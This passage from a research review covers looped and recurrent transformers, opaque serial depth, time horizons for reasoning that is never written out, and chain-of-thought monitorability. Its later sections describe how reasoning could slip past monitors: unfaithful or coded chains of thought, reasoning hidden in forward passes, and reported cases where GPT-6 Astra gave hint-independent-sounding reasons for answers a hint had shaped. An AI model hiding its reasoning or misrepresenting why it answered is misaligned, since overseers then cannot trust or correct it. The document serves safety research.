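### Gains on reasoning and recall

Saunshi and colleagues ran the cleanest test, comparing looped models with models of the same size and with models that use the same compute. On small synthetic tasks, depth was nearly all that mattered. When adding 32 three-digit numbers, a one-layer model got nothing right, one layer looped 12 times got 99.6%, and a model with 12 separate layers got 100%.

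They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of text. The largest had 24 layers and 1 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The looped model has as many parameters as the 12-layer model and uses as much compute as the 24-layer model.

| Test | 12 layers | 12 layers, looped twice | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from memory | 8.2 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
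| Questions about a supplied text | 26.9 | 30.8 | 33.9 |
| Mathematical word problems | 26.7 | 34.3 | 29.3 |
| Following variable assignments | 35.7 | 51.2 | 47.5 |

Looping closed about a third of the gap on recall and more than all of it on the last two rows, which matches the forecast. Accuracy also rose roughly with the logarithm of total depth, so doubling the number of loops added about the same number of points each time.

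Expressivity can't explain why the looped model beat the 24-layer one, because a 24-layer model can store the same 12 layers twice and compute the same function. The advantage must come from the weights that training produces. Saunshi and colleagues also trained an ordinary 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed its blocks of layers to resemble each other. The penalty raised the model's score on word problems from 29.3% to 36.4% without adding depth or reducing recall.

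Geiping and colleagues compared Huginn with a version that ran its core only once. Both had 3.5 billion parameters and were trained on the same 180 billion tokens, but the looped model used far more compute. It scored 9.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, while the single-pass version scored 1.8%. The researchers write that looping helped more on harder tasks, such as the science questions of ARC-Challenge, than on SciQ, which mostly tests recall. In percentage points, however, the gain was smaller on ARC-Challenge (2.2) than on SciQ (7.4).

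After training on 800 billion tokens, Huginn scored 34.8% on the maths test GSM8K with 32 loops and 0% with one. A later 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored lower on GSM8K, at 28.9%, but higher on the broad knowledge test MMLU, at 50.2% to Huginn's 31.4%. That contrast fits the forecast, but it may also reflect Huginn's training data, which leaned heavily towards mathematics and code. Training Huginn took nearly as much compute as a 32-billion-parameter transformer would need.

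The number of useful loops depended on the task and the prompt. HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion, needed about eight. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no worked examples in the prompt, and after about 32 loops with 25 to 50 examples. But the model stopped earlier on high-school mathematics than on moral scenarios, so the number of loops it uses is not a simple measure of a task's serial depth. The model still wrote out its steps on GSM8K, so these results don't show loops replacing a written trace.

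The Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* reports that they match standard models with up to 12 billion parameters and, based on controlled experiments, attributes this to better use of knowledge rather than more knowledge. Running 2.6 billion parameters four times takes about as much arithmetic per token as running a 10-billion-parameter model once, so looping mainly saves memory for the weights.

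### Passing the hidden state to the next token

Two designs from 2026 carry hidden results forward without running extra layers for each written token. In an ordinary transformer, only the chosen token returns to the bottom layer. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, that is at most 17 bits. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, also return the top layer's hidden state h, a vector of 1,536 numbers in their model. They combine it with the vector e of the new token:

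input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The token thus controls how much of each part of the hidden state passes through.

Writing T tokens with L layers still takes a chain of about T × L layers, so theorems about serial depth give no reason to expect a gain during generation. Any gain has to come from the wider channel or from training. Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters and compared them with standard models of the same design. The scores below are percentages after instruction tuning. The first row measures training compute by counting each token once for every pass the model makes over it.

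| | Standard, 200B tokens | Full-bandwidth, 200B | Standard, 400B | Full-bandwidth, 400B | Standard, 1T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token passes (billions) | 218 | 310 | 418 | 654 | 1,018 |
| GSM8K | 62.9 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 70.7 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 | 42.4 | 45.6 | 46.4 | 49.0 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (code, three tries) | 37.2 | 45.1 | 44.9 | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (code, three tries) | 38.6 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 |

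The full-bandwidth model trained on 200 billion tokens roughly matched the standard model trained on 400 billion, using about a quarter less compute. Several gaps are small enough to be chance, since MATH-500 has only 500 problems. Scores for following instructions and writing hardly changed. The wider channel might also shorten written reasoning, though in one set of runs the average MATH-500 answer fell only from 620 tokens to 607.

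In *T2MLR*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead pass on a state from the middle of the network. In their best small model, which has 30 layers, the output of layer 18 for one token goes into layer 13 for the next. They trained models with 135 million to 1 billion parameters on 10 to 50 billion tokens and compared them with standard models of the same size trained on the same data. At 1 billion parameters, their model averaged 52.4% on seven general tests, compared with 51.4% for the standard model. After further training on each task, the difference was larger on reasoning. Their model scored 26.5% compared with 23.3% on questions that combine several facts, and 36.7% compared with 32.4% on word problems.

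The standard model does better on the general tests when the two models are matched by compute. At 135 million parameters, the recurrent model averaged 44.1% and the standard model 42.8%, but the recurrent model took 2.24 times as long to train. A standard model given that much time reached 45.3%. Cai and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison on the reasoning tasks. Ordinary looping made little difference at the same size and with the same data. Running all layers twice gave 43.0%, and running the middle layers three times gave 42.7%.

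The recurrence brought a large gain where theory most clearly predicts one. In a synthetic task, the model had to track the order of five cards as they were shuffled and look up each order in a table given in the prompt. A four-layer T²MLR model learned this almost perfectly for sequences of up to 32 shuffles, the longest used in training. A four-layer transformer and a classical recurrent network of the same size failed.

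### Why looped models are hard to train

Almost any setup worked at small scale, but Geiping and colleagues had two large training runs fail before one succeeded. In the first, every loop mixed the positions further, until the model had the same hidden state for every token. In the second, the model learned not to use the state from the previous loop, so it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. Extra normalisation within each layer and a much lower learning rate solved both problems.

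The full-bandwidth transformer had a similar problem. Models trained with at most two passes became unstable when the feedback continued for longer. Using three passes in 3% of the training batches kept a model stable for 1,000 passes after 200 billion tokens of training, but the same recipe failed at 400 billion. Using more three-pass batches, or including some with four passes, fixed the instability.

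Passing a state between tokens also runs into the parallelism trade-off, because exact training would have to process the text one token at a time. Both designs approximate exact training by running the whole text in parallel, shifting the resulting states one position to the right, and feeding them into another pass. After k passes, information has moved at most k − 1 tokens along the new channel. In their larger runs, Wang and colleagues use a single ordinary pass for the first three quarters of pretraining and only then add batches with more passes. Cai and colleagues use 16 passes through the middle layers.

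With three parallel passes, the approximation reproduced 99.9% of the full-bandwidth model's next-token choices on four written solutions averaging 420 tokens. Once the text is fixed, the hidden states therefore seem to add only a few passes' worth of serial depth, and the long chain of dependent steps still runs through the written tokens. A hidden state that needed 420 sequential steps would be much harder to train with this approximation.

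These designs slow generation only slightly. The full-bandwidth transformer generates text 2.3% more slowly than a standard one, and T²MLR at most about 8% more slowly. Looping over depth, by contrast, keeps all positions parallel in training, but every extra loop adds time and arithmetic for each token generated.

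## How much reasoning can stay unwritten

Developers read their models' chains of thought, usually with the help of another model, to catch misbehaviour that the final answers would not reveal. This works only for reasoning that the model writes down. Theorems about serial depth give an upper limit on how many dependent steps a model can take between two written tokens, and researchers can estimate that limit from the model's design before training begins.

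### Why long reasoning has to pass through tokens

In an ordinary transformer, only a written token can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, so models have to write out reasoning on hard enough tasks. They also tend to write it out on tasks they could solve without doing so. Further training could remove that tendency, but it can't remove the need on harder tasks because it doesn't add layers.

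By this argument, a model has to write down very little of its reasoning. In a model with 80 layers, a computation 10,000 layers deep needs only about 125 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, those tokens hold at most about 2,100 bits, and everything else can stay in the hidden states.

The argument also doesn't show that anyone can understand the tokens. A model could use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues expect chains of thought to be readable by default because models learn to write from human text. That expectation depends on how models are trained, and they warn that heavy reinforcement learning might make the chains less readable. A readable chain can also be unfaithful, meaning it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. The written reasoning might look harmless while the incriminating part fits inside the forward passes. Some harmful actions may also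 need so little reasoning that a model doesn't have to write any of it down. Korbak and colleagues think the most severe risks probably require extended reasoning, but they call this an open question.

### Measuring the hidden part

Counting layers is a crude way to measure hidden reasoning, because designers disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use circuits instead. A gate in their circuits can add, multiply or compare two numbers, or apply a piecewise smooth function to one number. The depth of a function f is then

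Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (the longest path in C)

where C ranges over all circuits of polynomial size that compute f. The size limit rules out giant lookup tables. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any computation that runs from one set of interpretable points to the next without passing through another. In a standard language model, the interpretable points are the tokens.

The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products. Adding four products in pairs takes two rounds. The hidden neurons then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

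| Layer | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

With 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer, the additions would take ten rounds instead of two, and the total depth would be 25. The network would have tens of thousands of times as many weights but less than three times the depth.

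The depth of 9 is a loose upper bound. With its weights fixed, this network is a piecewise linear function of a single number, which the definition allows as one gate, so its true depth is 1. Language models have far too many inputs to be reduced to a gate this way, but nobody knows how to find a language model's shallowest circuit, and all published figures are upper bounds.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out the bounds by hand. T is the number of tokens in the context.

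| Model | Bound | At maximum context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the context of the largest model adds only 20 to a depth of more than 11,000. The researchers also released a program that produces such bounds in seconds, but its figures are about 28% higher. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the weights, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The two models use similar amounts of computation per token, but the mixture model has only 28 layers, which may account for much of the difference.

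The growth rates matter more to a forecaster than the totals. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the length of the vectors and R the number of hidden reasoning steps. The last column leaves out constant factors and assumes 80 layers, vectors of length 8,192, a context of 131,072 tokens and 10,000 reasoning steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L(log T + log D) | 2,400 |
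| Classical recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 1.7 million |
| Latent reasoning, as in Coconut | L · R · (log T + log D) | 24 million |
| Hidden memory kept between conversations | No bound in these terms | – |

The recurrent network is deep because its state can pass through the whole text without becoming a token. In Coconut, each reasoning step adds a full forward pass to the hidden chain of computation. A model that can read, process and rewrite a memory of hidden states can extend this chain indefinitely.

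A model's opaque depth depends on which points in its computation count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from those points alone, or asking what training optimised those points for. They acknowledge that both approaches require judgement. In text diffusion models, for example, each denoising step outputs tokens. If those tokens count as interpretable, the opaque depth is that of one pass, but a half-finished page of text may explain much less than a chain of thought.

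### Redwood's version and the trend in open models

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has tried to reduce the judgement involved. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's outputs as interpretable if they meet three conditions. Pretraining must have taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images. Developers must not have added new kinds of output, such as hidden vectors or invented tokens. Developers must also not have trained the model to use its original kinds of output as a code for another kind of data.

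The measure allows ordinary reinforcement learning, even if the chain of thought turns into gibberish. As a result, a laboratory can settle a model's depth before training it, but low depth no longer implies readable reasoning. The measure also ignores any amount of text passed between agents or saved as notes, because text always ends a hidden path.

A gate in this version can apply any function to two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have up to 10^26 gates. One gate can therefore multiply two activations by fixed weights, add the products and apply ReLU. This more generous gate cuts the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954. For a standard transformer with context length S and vectors of length d, the depth is roughly

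L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

An 80-layer model with vectors of length d = 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 80 × 86 = 6,880. Doubling the vector length adds 320, doubling the context adds 80, and doubling the number of layers adds 6,880. Depth therefore depends mostly on the number of layers. Laboratories have had little reason to add layers, because longer chains of thought add serial steps so easily.

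Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years, roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If active parameters grow as the square root of training compute, depth grows as the eighth root of training compute. Training compute has historically grown fivefold a year, so depth would grow by a factor of 5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22 a year, doubling every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000, and the researchers would be surprised if a closed one had more than twice that.

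Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are outliers. Kimi-K3 uses layers related to DeltaNet. Its updates can be combined in pairs, which keeps the increase in depth moderate, but Sheffield and colleagues still find it somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth comes from a normalisation routine that repeats many tiny steps. The routine works on 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights, so it can't be doing any hidden reasoning. The researchers call this result a flaw in their measure.

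The full-bandwidth transformer may be another awkward case. Its depth by this measure grows with every token it writes, but the test by Wang and colleagues suggests the trained model uses very little of it.

### Time horizons without written reasoning

Depth is an estimate of what a model could do silently. To find out what models actually do, researchers make them answer at once and estimate a time horizon, the human working time of tasks on which they succeed half the time. They estimate how long each task takes a person and fit a curve to the model's results. The fits below have the form

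p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and s measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025) applied the method to easy competition mathematics and put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 3.5 minutes. Greenblatt got the human times by having Opus 4.5 itself, with reasoning switched on, estimate how long the median participant in the AIME competition would need for each problem.

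*Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper by Gould, Ward and colleagues, extended this to more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, including mathematics, puzzles, coding and science. Most of the tasks require a single-token answer, so a model can't use its answer as a scratchpad. The fit corrects for lucky guesses and allows for uncertainty in the human times. It gave GPT-5.5 a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one for Opus 4.5, because the two come from different tasks.

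*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a later post by the same team, restates the paper's forecasts. Using models released between 2019 and April 2026, the team had predicted a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. That increase is about two doublings, so the forecasts imply that the horizon doubles about once a year or slightly slower.

Apart from the wide intervals, the main difficulty is getting models to perform at their full ability. A model may fail because it can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, or because it isn't used to answering directly. Sheffield and colleagues point out that extensive fine-tuning would help with the second cause but might also teach the model new skills.

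### Why horizons can rise when depth hardly does

The horizon doubles about once a year, while depth doubles every three to four years. The horizon can grow faster because depth limits how much computation is available, while the horizon reflects how much of that computation a model has learned to use. Models seem to start far below the limit. For example, the small Llama and Qwen models couldn't silently track a few swaps, even though they had enough layers to do so. Better training can close part of that gap without adding layers.

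Models can also do more with the same depth by working in parallel. A wider model can try several approaches at once, and one that has seen more problems can recognise an answer that a person would have to work out. For the same reason, the time a person takes on a task is a poor measure of how many serial steps it requires. Someone might spend half an hour looking up facts that a model recalls in a few layers, but only half a minute on a puzzle that needs dozens of dependent deductions.

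Forecasters can therefore rely on the depth limit for extreme cases. A transformer that reasons in text will not carry out a million steps that no method can shorten without writing any of them down. But the limit gives no reason to think that horizons will stop at three or thirty minutes. Nobody has worked out what horizon a depth of 10,000 would allow, and the answer would differ by task.

### GPT-6 Astra and its reported recurrent depth

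In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes how this alarmed safety researchers, who feared that part of the model's reasoning would no longer appear as text.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, blamed "confused reporting". In a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, he said that the computation graphs of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. If so, Astra is very different from Coconut, whose depth multiplies with every step of reasoning. But a factor of two is not a small difference in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may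 have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. At the rate open models have been getting deeper, a threefold increase would take more than five years.

The statement also doesn't specify whether OpenAI measured depth per token or over a whole answer. The two could differ enormously for a looped model that saves memory by sharing its stored attention entries between loops, as Huginn can. Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument*, describes a model that runs ten loops per token but stores entries for only five. Its sixth loop overwrites the entry from its first. When the model processes the next token, the first loop reads that entry, so it starts from a result already five loops deep. Each token can add about five more loops to the hidden chain, so after 1,000 tokens the chain could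 be about 5,000 loops long, regardless of what text the tokens contain.

There is no public evidence that Astra shares entries this way. One reader replied that OpenAI's other statements seem to rule out recurrence, and would be close to lies if Astra did share entries like this. Sheffield and colleagues agree that such sharing makes depth grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

### How well monitors can read Astra

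OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a decline in monitorability, which is how well an observer can infer a model's behaviour from what it writes. In each test, Astra performed a task, then GPT-5.6 Sol acted as the monitor and answered a question about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a planted hint had influenced Astra's answer. The score combines the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor caught and the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly cleared. OpenAI averaged the scores over many tests and compared them with the results when Sol performed the tasks instead.

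When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than Sol at most chain lengths, though the gap narrowed for longer chains. Astra also scored lower when the monitor saw everything, but higher when the monitor saw only actions. Most of the gap in the chain-of-thought comparison came from Astra's shorter chains, some of which were empty or nearly so. In some tests, the gap remained between chains of the same length because Astra gave reasons that sounded independent of the hint for answers the hint had influenced.

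OpenAI says the chains are shorter because Astra is less inclined to write its reasoning down and also has less need to. When prevented from writing out its reasoning, Astra could complete far more tasks than earlier models, including tasks where it had to answer immediately with a number. The card mentions tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the horizon without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

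### Later measurements

The team behind *Think Fast* ran Astra on 37 of its benchmarks. The scores below are percentages without written reasoning.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Lookups of up to ten hops | 63 | 100 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1, abstract patterns | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2, harder patterns | 1 | 55 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 64 | 89 |
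| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen, arithmetic puzzles | 3 | 15 |

Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, which made its horizon hard to estimate. On the tasks with short answers, the fitted success rate was 80% at one minute and didn't fall to 50% until 2.5 hours. On a curve that flat, raising the success rate from 50% to 55% doubles the horizon. The team therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra had nearly solved gave an estimate of 9 minutes. The team's best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, in line with the UK institute's estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics.

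In the comments on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a reader objected that the imaginary benchmarks largely determine the upper end of the interval. Going by the data, Astra might well solve half of the tasks that take people two to four hours. The reader would conclude only that Astra's horizon, if it has a meaningful one, is probably above 8 minutes. Even a horizon just above 8 minutes would exceed the forecast for 2028, within months of that forecast's publication.

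Other tests point the same way. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at answering questions that chain several facts together without using reasoning tokens. Baert gave OpenAI's models long lists of small calculations, each using earlier results, and asked for a final value. Astra could handle lists about four times as long as Sol and seven times as long as GPT-4. Baert then noticed that Astra could sometimes guess the result without doing every step, and wrote new versions using swaps, additions and bitwise operations to prevent this. All the models did worse on those, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

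### Does the architecture explain it?

Astra is much better than earlier models at controlling the form of its chain of thought when told to, for example by alternating upper and lower case. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes are not the reason. This control increased over the course of reinforcement learning, and OpenAI found that it correlates with the ability to solve tasks without written reasoning. But OpenAI made that claim about architecture only for the control, and doesn't say in the card what caused the improvement in silent problem-solving. Baert takes the calculation results as evidence that depth, however OpenAI defines it, is a poor guide to silent serial reasoning.

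Sheffield and colleagues think the cause is unclear, but that greater depth may have contributed significantly. Raschka is less worried about looping itself. Reusing layers doesn't stop a model from writing out its reasoning. It may reduce the need to, but so would making an ordinary model larger.

Astra's gains match what extra depth would produce fairly well. When Saunshi and colleagues ran a model's layers twice, the model improved far more on multi-step problems than on recall, and Astra's largest gains came on abstract patterns and causal reasoning. But some knowledge tests left little room for improvement, since GPT-5.5 already scored 81% on multiple-choice school exams. Astra's score also rose by only six points on Sudoku, which needs many deductions that depend on earlier ones. Any frontier model should have enough layers for ten lookups, so GPT-5.5's failures on them probably came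 from its training.

Training alone could have produced much of the change. Korbak and colleagues had warned that penalising long chains of thought might teach models to skip steps they would otherwise write down, although OpenAI hasn't said whether it penalised length in this case. A twofold or threefold increase in depth would make such training more effective, so training and depth may both have contributed. Separating their effects would require comparing two models trained in the same way at different depths, which only OpenAI could do for Astra.

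## Which failures to expect on longer tasks

Models fail more often as tasks get longer, even though a model that can write out its reasoning rarely lacks the serial depth it needs. These failures have at least three causes, and expressivity results are relevant to only two of them.

The simplest failure is an occasional slip, such as a miscopied digit. If every step has the same small chance of error, the success rate falls smoothly and exponentially with the number of steps. A model can also run out of a fixed budget of tokens or layers. It then does well up to a certain problem size and mostly fails beyond it, as the two-layer graph models did on paths of more than nine steps. Finally, a model that has to answer at once may have no way to carry out the serial steps, but those failures disappear when it can write its state down.

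| Cause | Success as tasks get longer | What should help | What expressivity predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | Smooth exponential decline | Checking or repeating single steps | Nothing |
| Fixed budget of tokens or layers | Sharp drop at a certain size | A larger budget, which moves the drop | How fast the budget must grow, but not where the drop comes |
| Missing serial steps | Failure of direct answers | Writing down the state | Eventual failure, under the usual conjectures, but not at what size |

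It is often impossible to distinguish these failures from a single accuracy curve. Lee and colleagues found a sharp token threshold for each question, but accuracy declines smoothly on a benchmark that mixes questions with different thresholds. It is more informative to change one condition at a time, such as the token limit or whether the model is allowed to write, and see whether the curve moves.

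### The slip formula

If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never recovers from an error, it gets through n steps with probability p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for the number of steps at which success falls to a given rate s:

n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
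|---|---|---|
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy on a short test from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues warn that short benchmarks can therefore make progress seem to slow when it hasn't.

Checking each step slows the decline in a model's chance of success as tasks get longer, but the decline is still exponential. Suppose a check catches nine out of ten errors, and the model redoes any step that fails it. The error rate drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000, so the task length at which the model has an even chance of finishing without an error rises from 69 steps to nearly 700.

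Repairing old mistakes changes the shape of the curve. If a correct state goes wrong with probability 1% at each step, and the model repairs a wrong state with probability 20%, then in the long run the state is correct

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95%

of the time, however long the task. The slip formula therefore suits tasks in which one error is fatal, and is too pessimistic for work such as programming, where tests reveal many mistakes and the model can go back and fix them.

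### Carrying out a long plan

Sinha and colleagues measured errors on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and writes the new running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn.

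Expressivity gives no reason to expect this, since the model writes down its state after every turn and each turn takes only one lookup and one addition. The slip formula doesn't fit either, because accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. With a fully correct record, open models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals the record contained, the worse the models did. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to continue text in the most likely way, since a series of mistakes is likely to be followed by another.

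Larger models were just as prone to this effect. Telling models to check their answers didn't fully solve it, but deleting the earlier turns helped. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. So models without reasoning can do worse on long tasks than the slip formula predicts.

In another test, models received many words at once and had to give the total in one reply. Each model's score was the longest list on which it was right at least 80% of the time. Without writing out steps, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get beyond six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

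This failure goes away with written steps, but that doesn't prove that a task is inherently serial. It looks like a case of missing serial steps, and Sinha and colleagues connect it to the theorems about single passes. But adding a list of numbers is in TC0, and they concede that a model could in theory do this task in parallel. As with the swaps of objects, the models probably never learned a one-pass method.

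If GPT-5's errors were all independent slips, an 80% success rate at 2,176 steps would imply an average of one slip every 9,750 steps or so, and the success rate would fall to 50% at about 6,760 steps. A sudden drop well before 6,760 steps would suggest a budget limit.

### The Illusion of Thinking dispute

In June 2025, Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) started a public argument about which of these causes was at work. The paper tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be increased step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves.

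All the reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on small puzzles and failed completely beyond some size. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on reasoning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, blames the design of the experiment. At about ten tokens per move, the full Tower of Hanoi solution fits in 64,000 tokens with 12 disks but not with 13. Some models broke off with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". In River Crossing, another puzzle, versions with six or more pairs of people have no solution, so the models could only fail. When Lawsen asked for a short program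 that solves the 15-disk tower, several models got it right in fewer than 5,000 tokens.

Output limits explain only part of the collapse. Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, well within the token limit, and that the test with programs was small. Writing a program that solves the puzzle also doesn't prove that a model can carry out thousands of moves, only that it knows the method. The impossible puzzles don't explain why Claude failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

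Some of the apparent collapse comes from plotting success against the number of disks. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so success falls steeply even if the slip rate per move is constant. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the slip formula gives 77% success with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. A constant slip rate also explains why supplying the algorithm didn't help, since the models already knew what to do.

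But a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the failures either. It would put the first error at about the same move whatever the number of disks, whereas Claude sometimes got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks and failed before move 50 with 12. The shrinking reasoning suggests that the models cut long answers short, which has the same effect as a budget even when they are far from the official limit. Expressivity results don't rule out solving any of these puzzles at these sizes. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a model that writes down each position needs only a simple rule to find the next move.

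The models in this dispute are well over a year old, and newer evidence comes mostly from other tasks. If a move were no harder than an addition, GPT-5's 2,176 additions in one reply would correspond to solving a tower of 11 disks. But sharp declines still occur. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, GPT-5 solved only 6% of the hardest puzzles.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned only the next move and the new position. A program passed that position to the next call, so no call included the long history that had misled the models in the running-total task.

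For each move, the system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the vote is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and the whole task succeeds with that number raised to the power of the number of moves. For 1,048,575 moves this gives:

| Lead required, k | 99% accuracy per answer | 99.9% accuracy per answer |
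|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |
| 2 | Practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | Over 99.99% |

The required voting lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total compute for s steps is proportional to s log s. Voting on longer pieces of the solution works much less well, because the compute needed grows exponentially with the length of the piece. At 99.9% accuracy per move, only 37% of attempts at a 1,000-move piece would be entirely correct.

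Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes. They discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Discarding these answers mattered mainly because errors weren't fully independent: the model made errors unusually often on some moves, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. If a wrong answer is more common than the right one at even one step, adding votes makes failure more likely.

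The result shows that a per-step error rate doesn't by itself limit the length of a task. It doesn't show that models can plan a million steps, because the prompt contained the strategy. The method also needs a task that divides into small steps, with a state short enough to pass from one step to the next and answers that are easy to compare. The million moves still had to be made one after another, though votes on the same move can run in parallel.

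### Why written steps may not carry over to longer problems

A model may also fail on long problems because all its training examples were shorter. Length generalisation means success on problems longer than those in training. The proof that written steps let a transformer imitate any Turing machine doesn't guarantee it.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, found a much lower limit when they added that requirement. They use C-RASP, a small programming language that, in tests by Altabaa and colleagues, best predicted which tasks transformers learn. In an idealised model of training, a transformer that has seen all sufficiently short examples can apply a procedure to longer ones if the procedure can be written in C-RASP. Kraus and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP program can generate the whole chain of thought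 for a problem, token by token from a fixed vocabulary, the problem is in TC0. For problems outside TC0, the idealised learner can fail on some longer tests, however long its training examples are.

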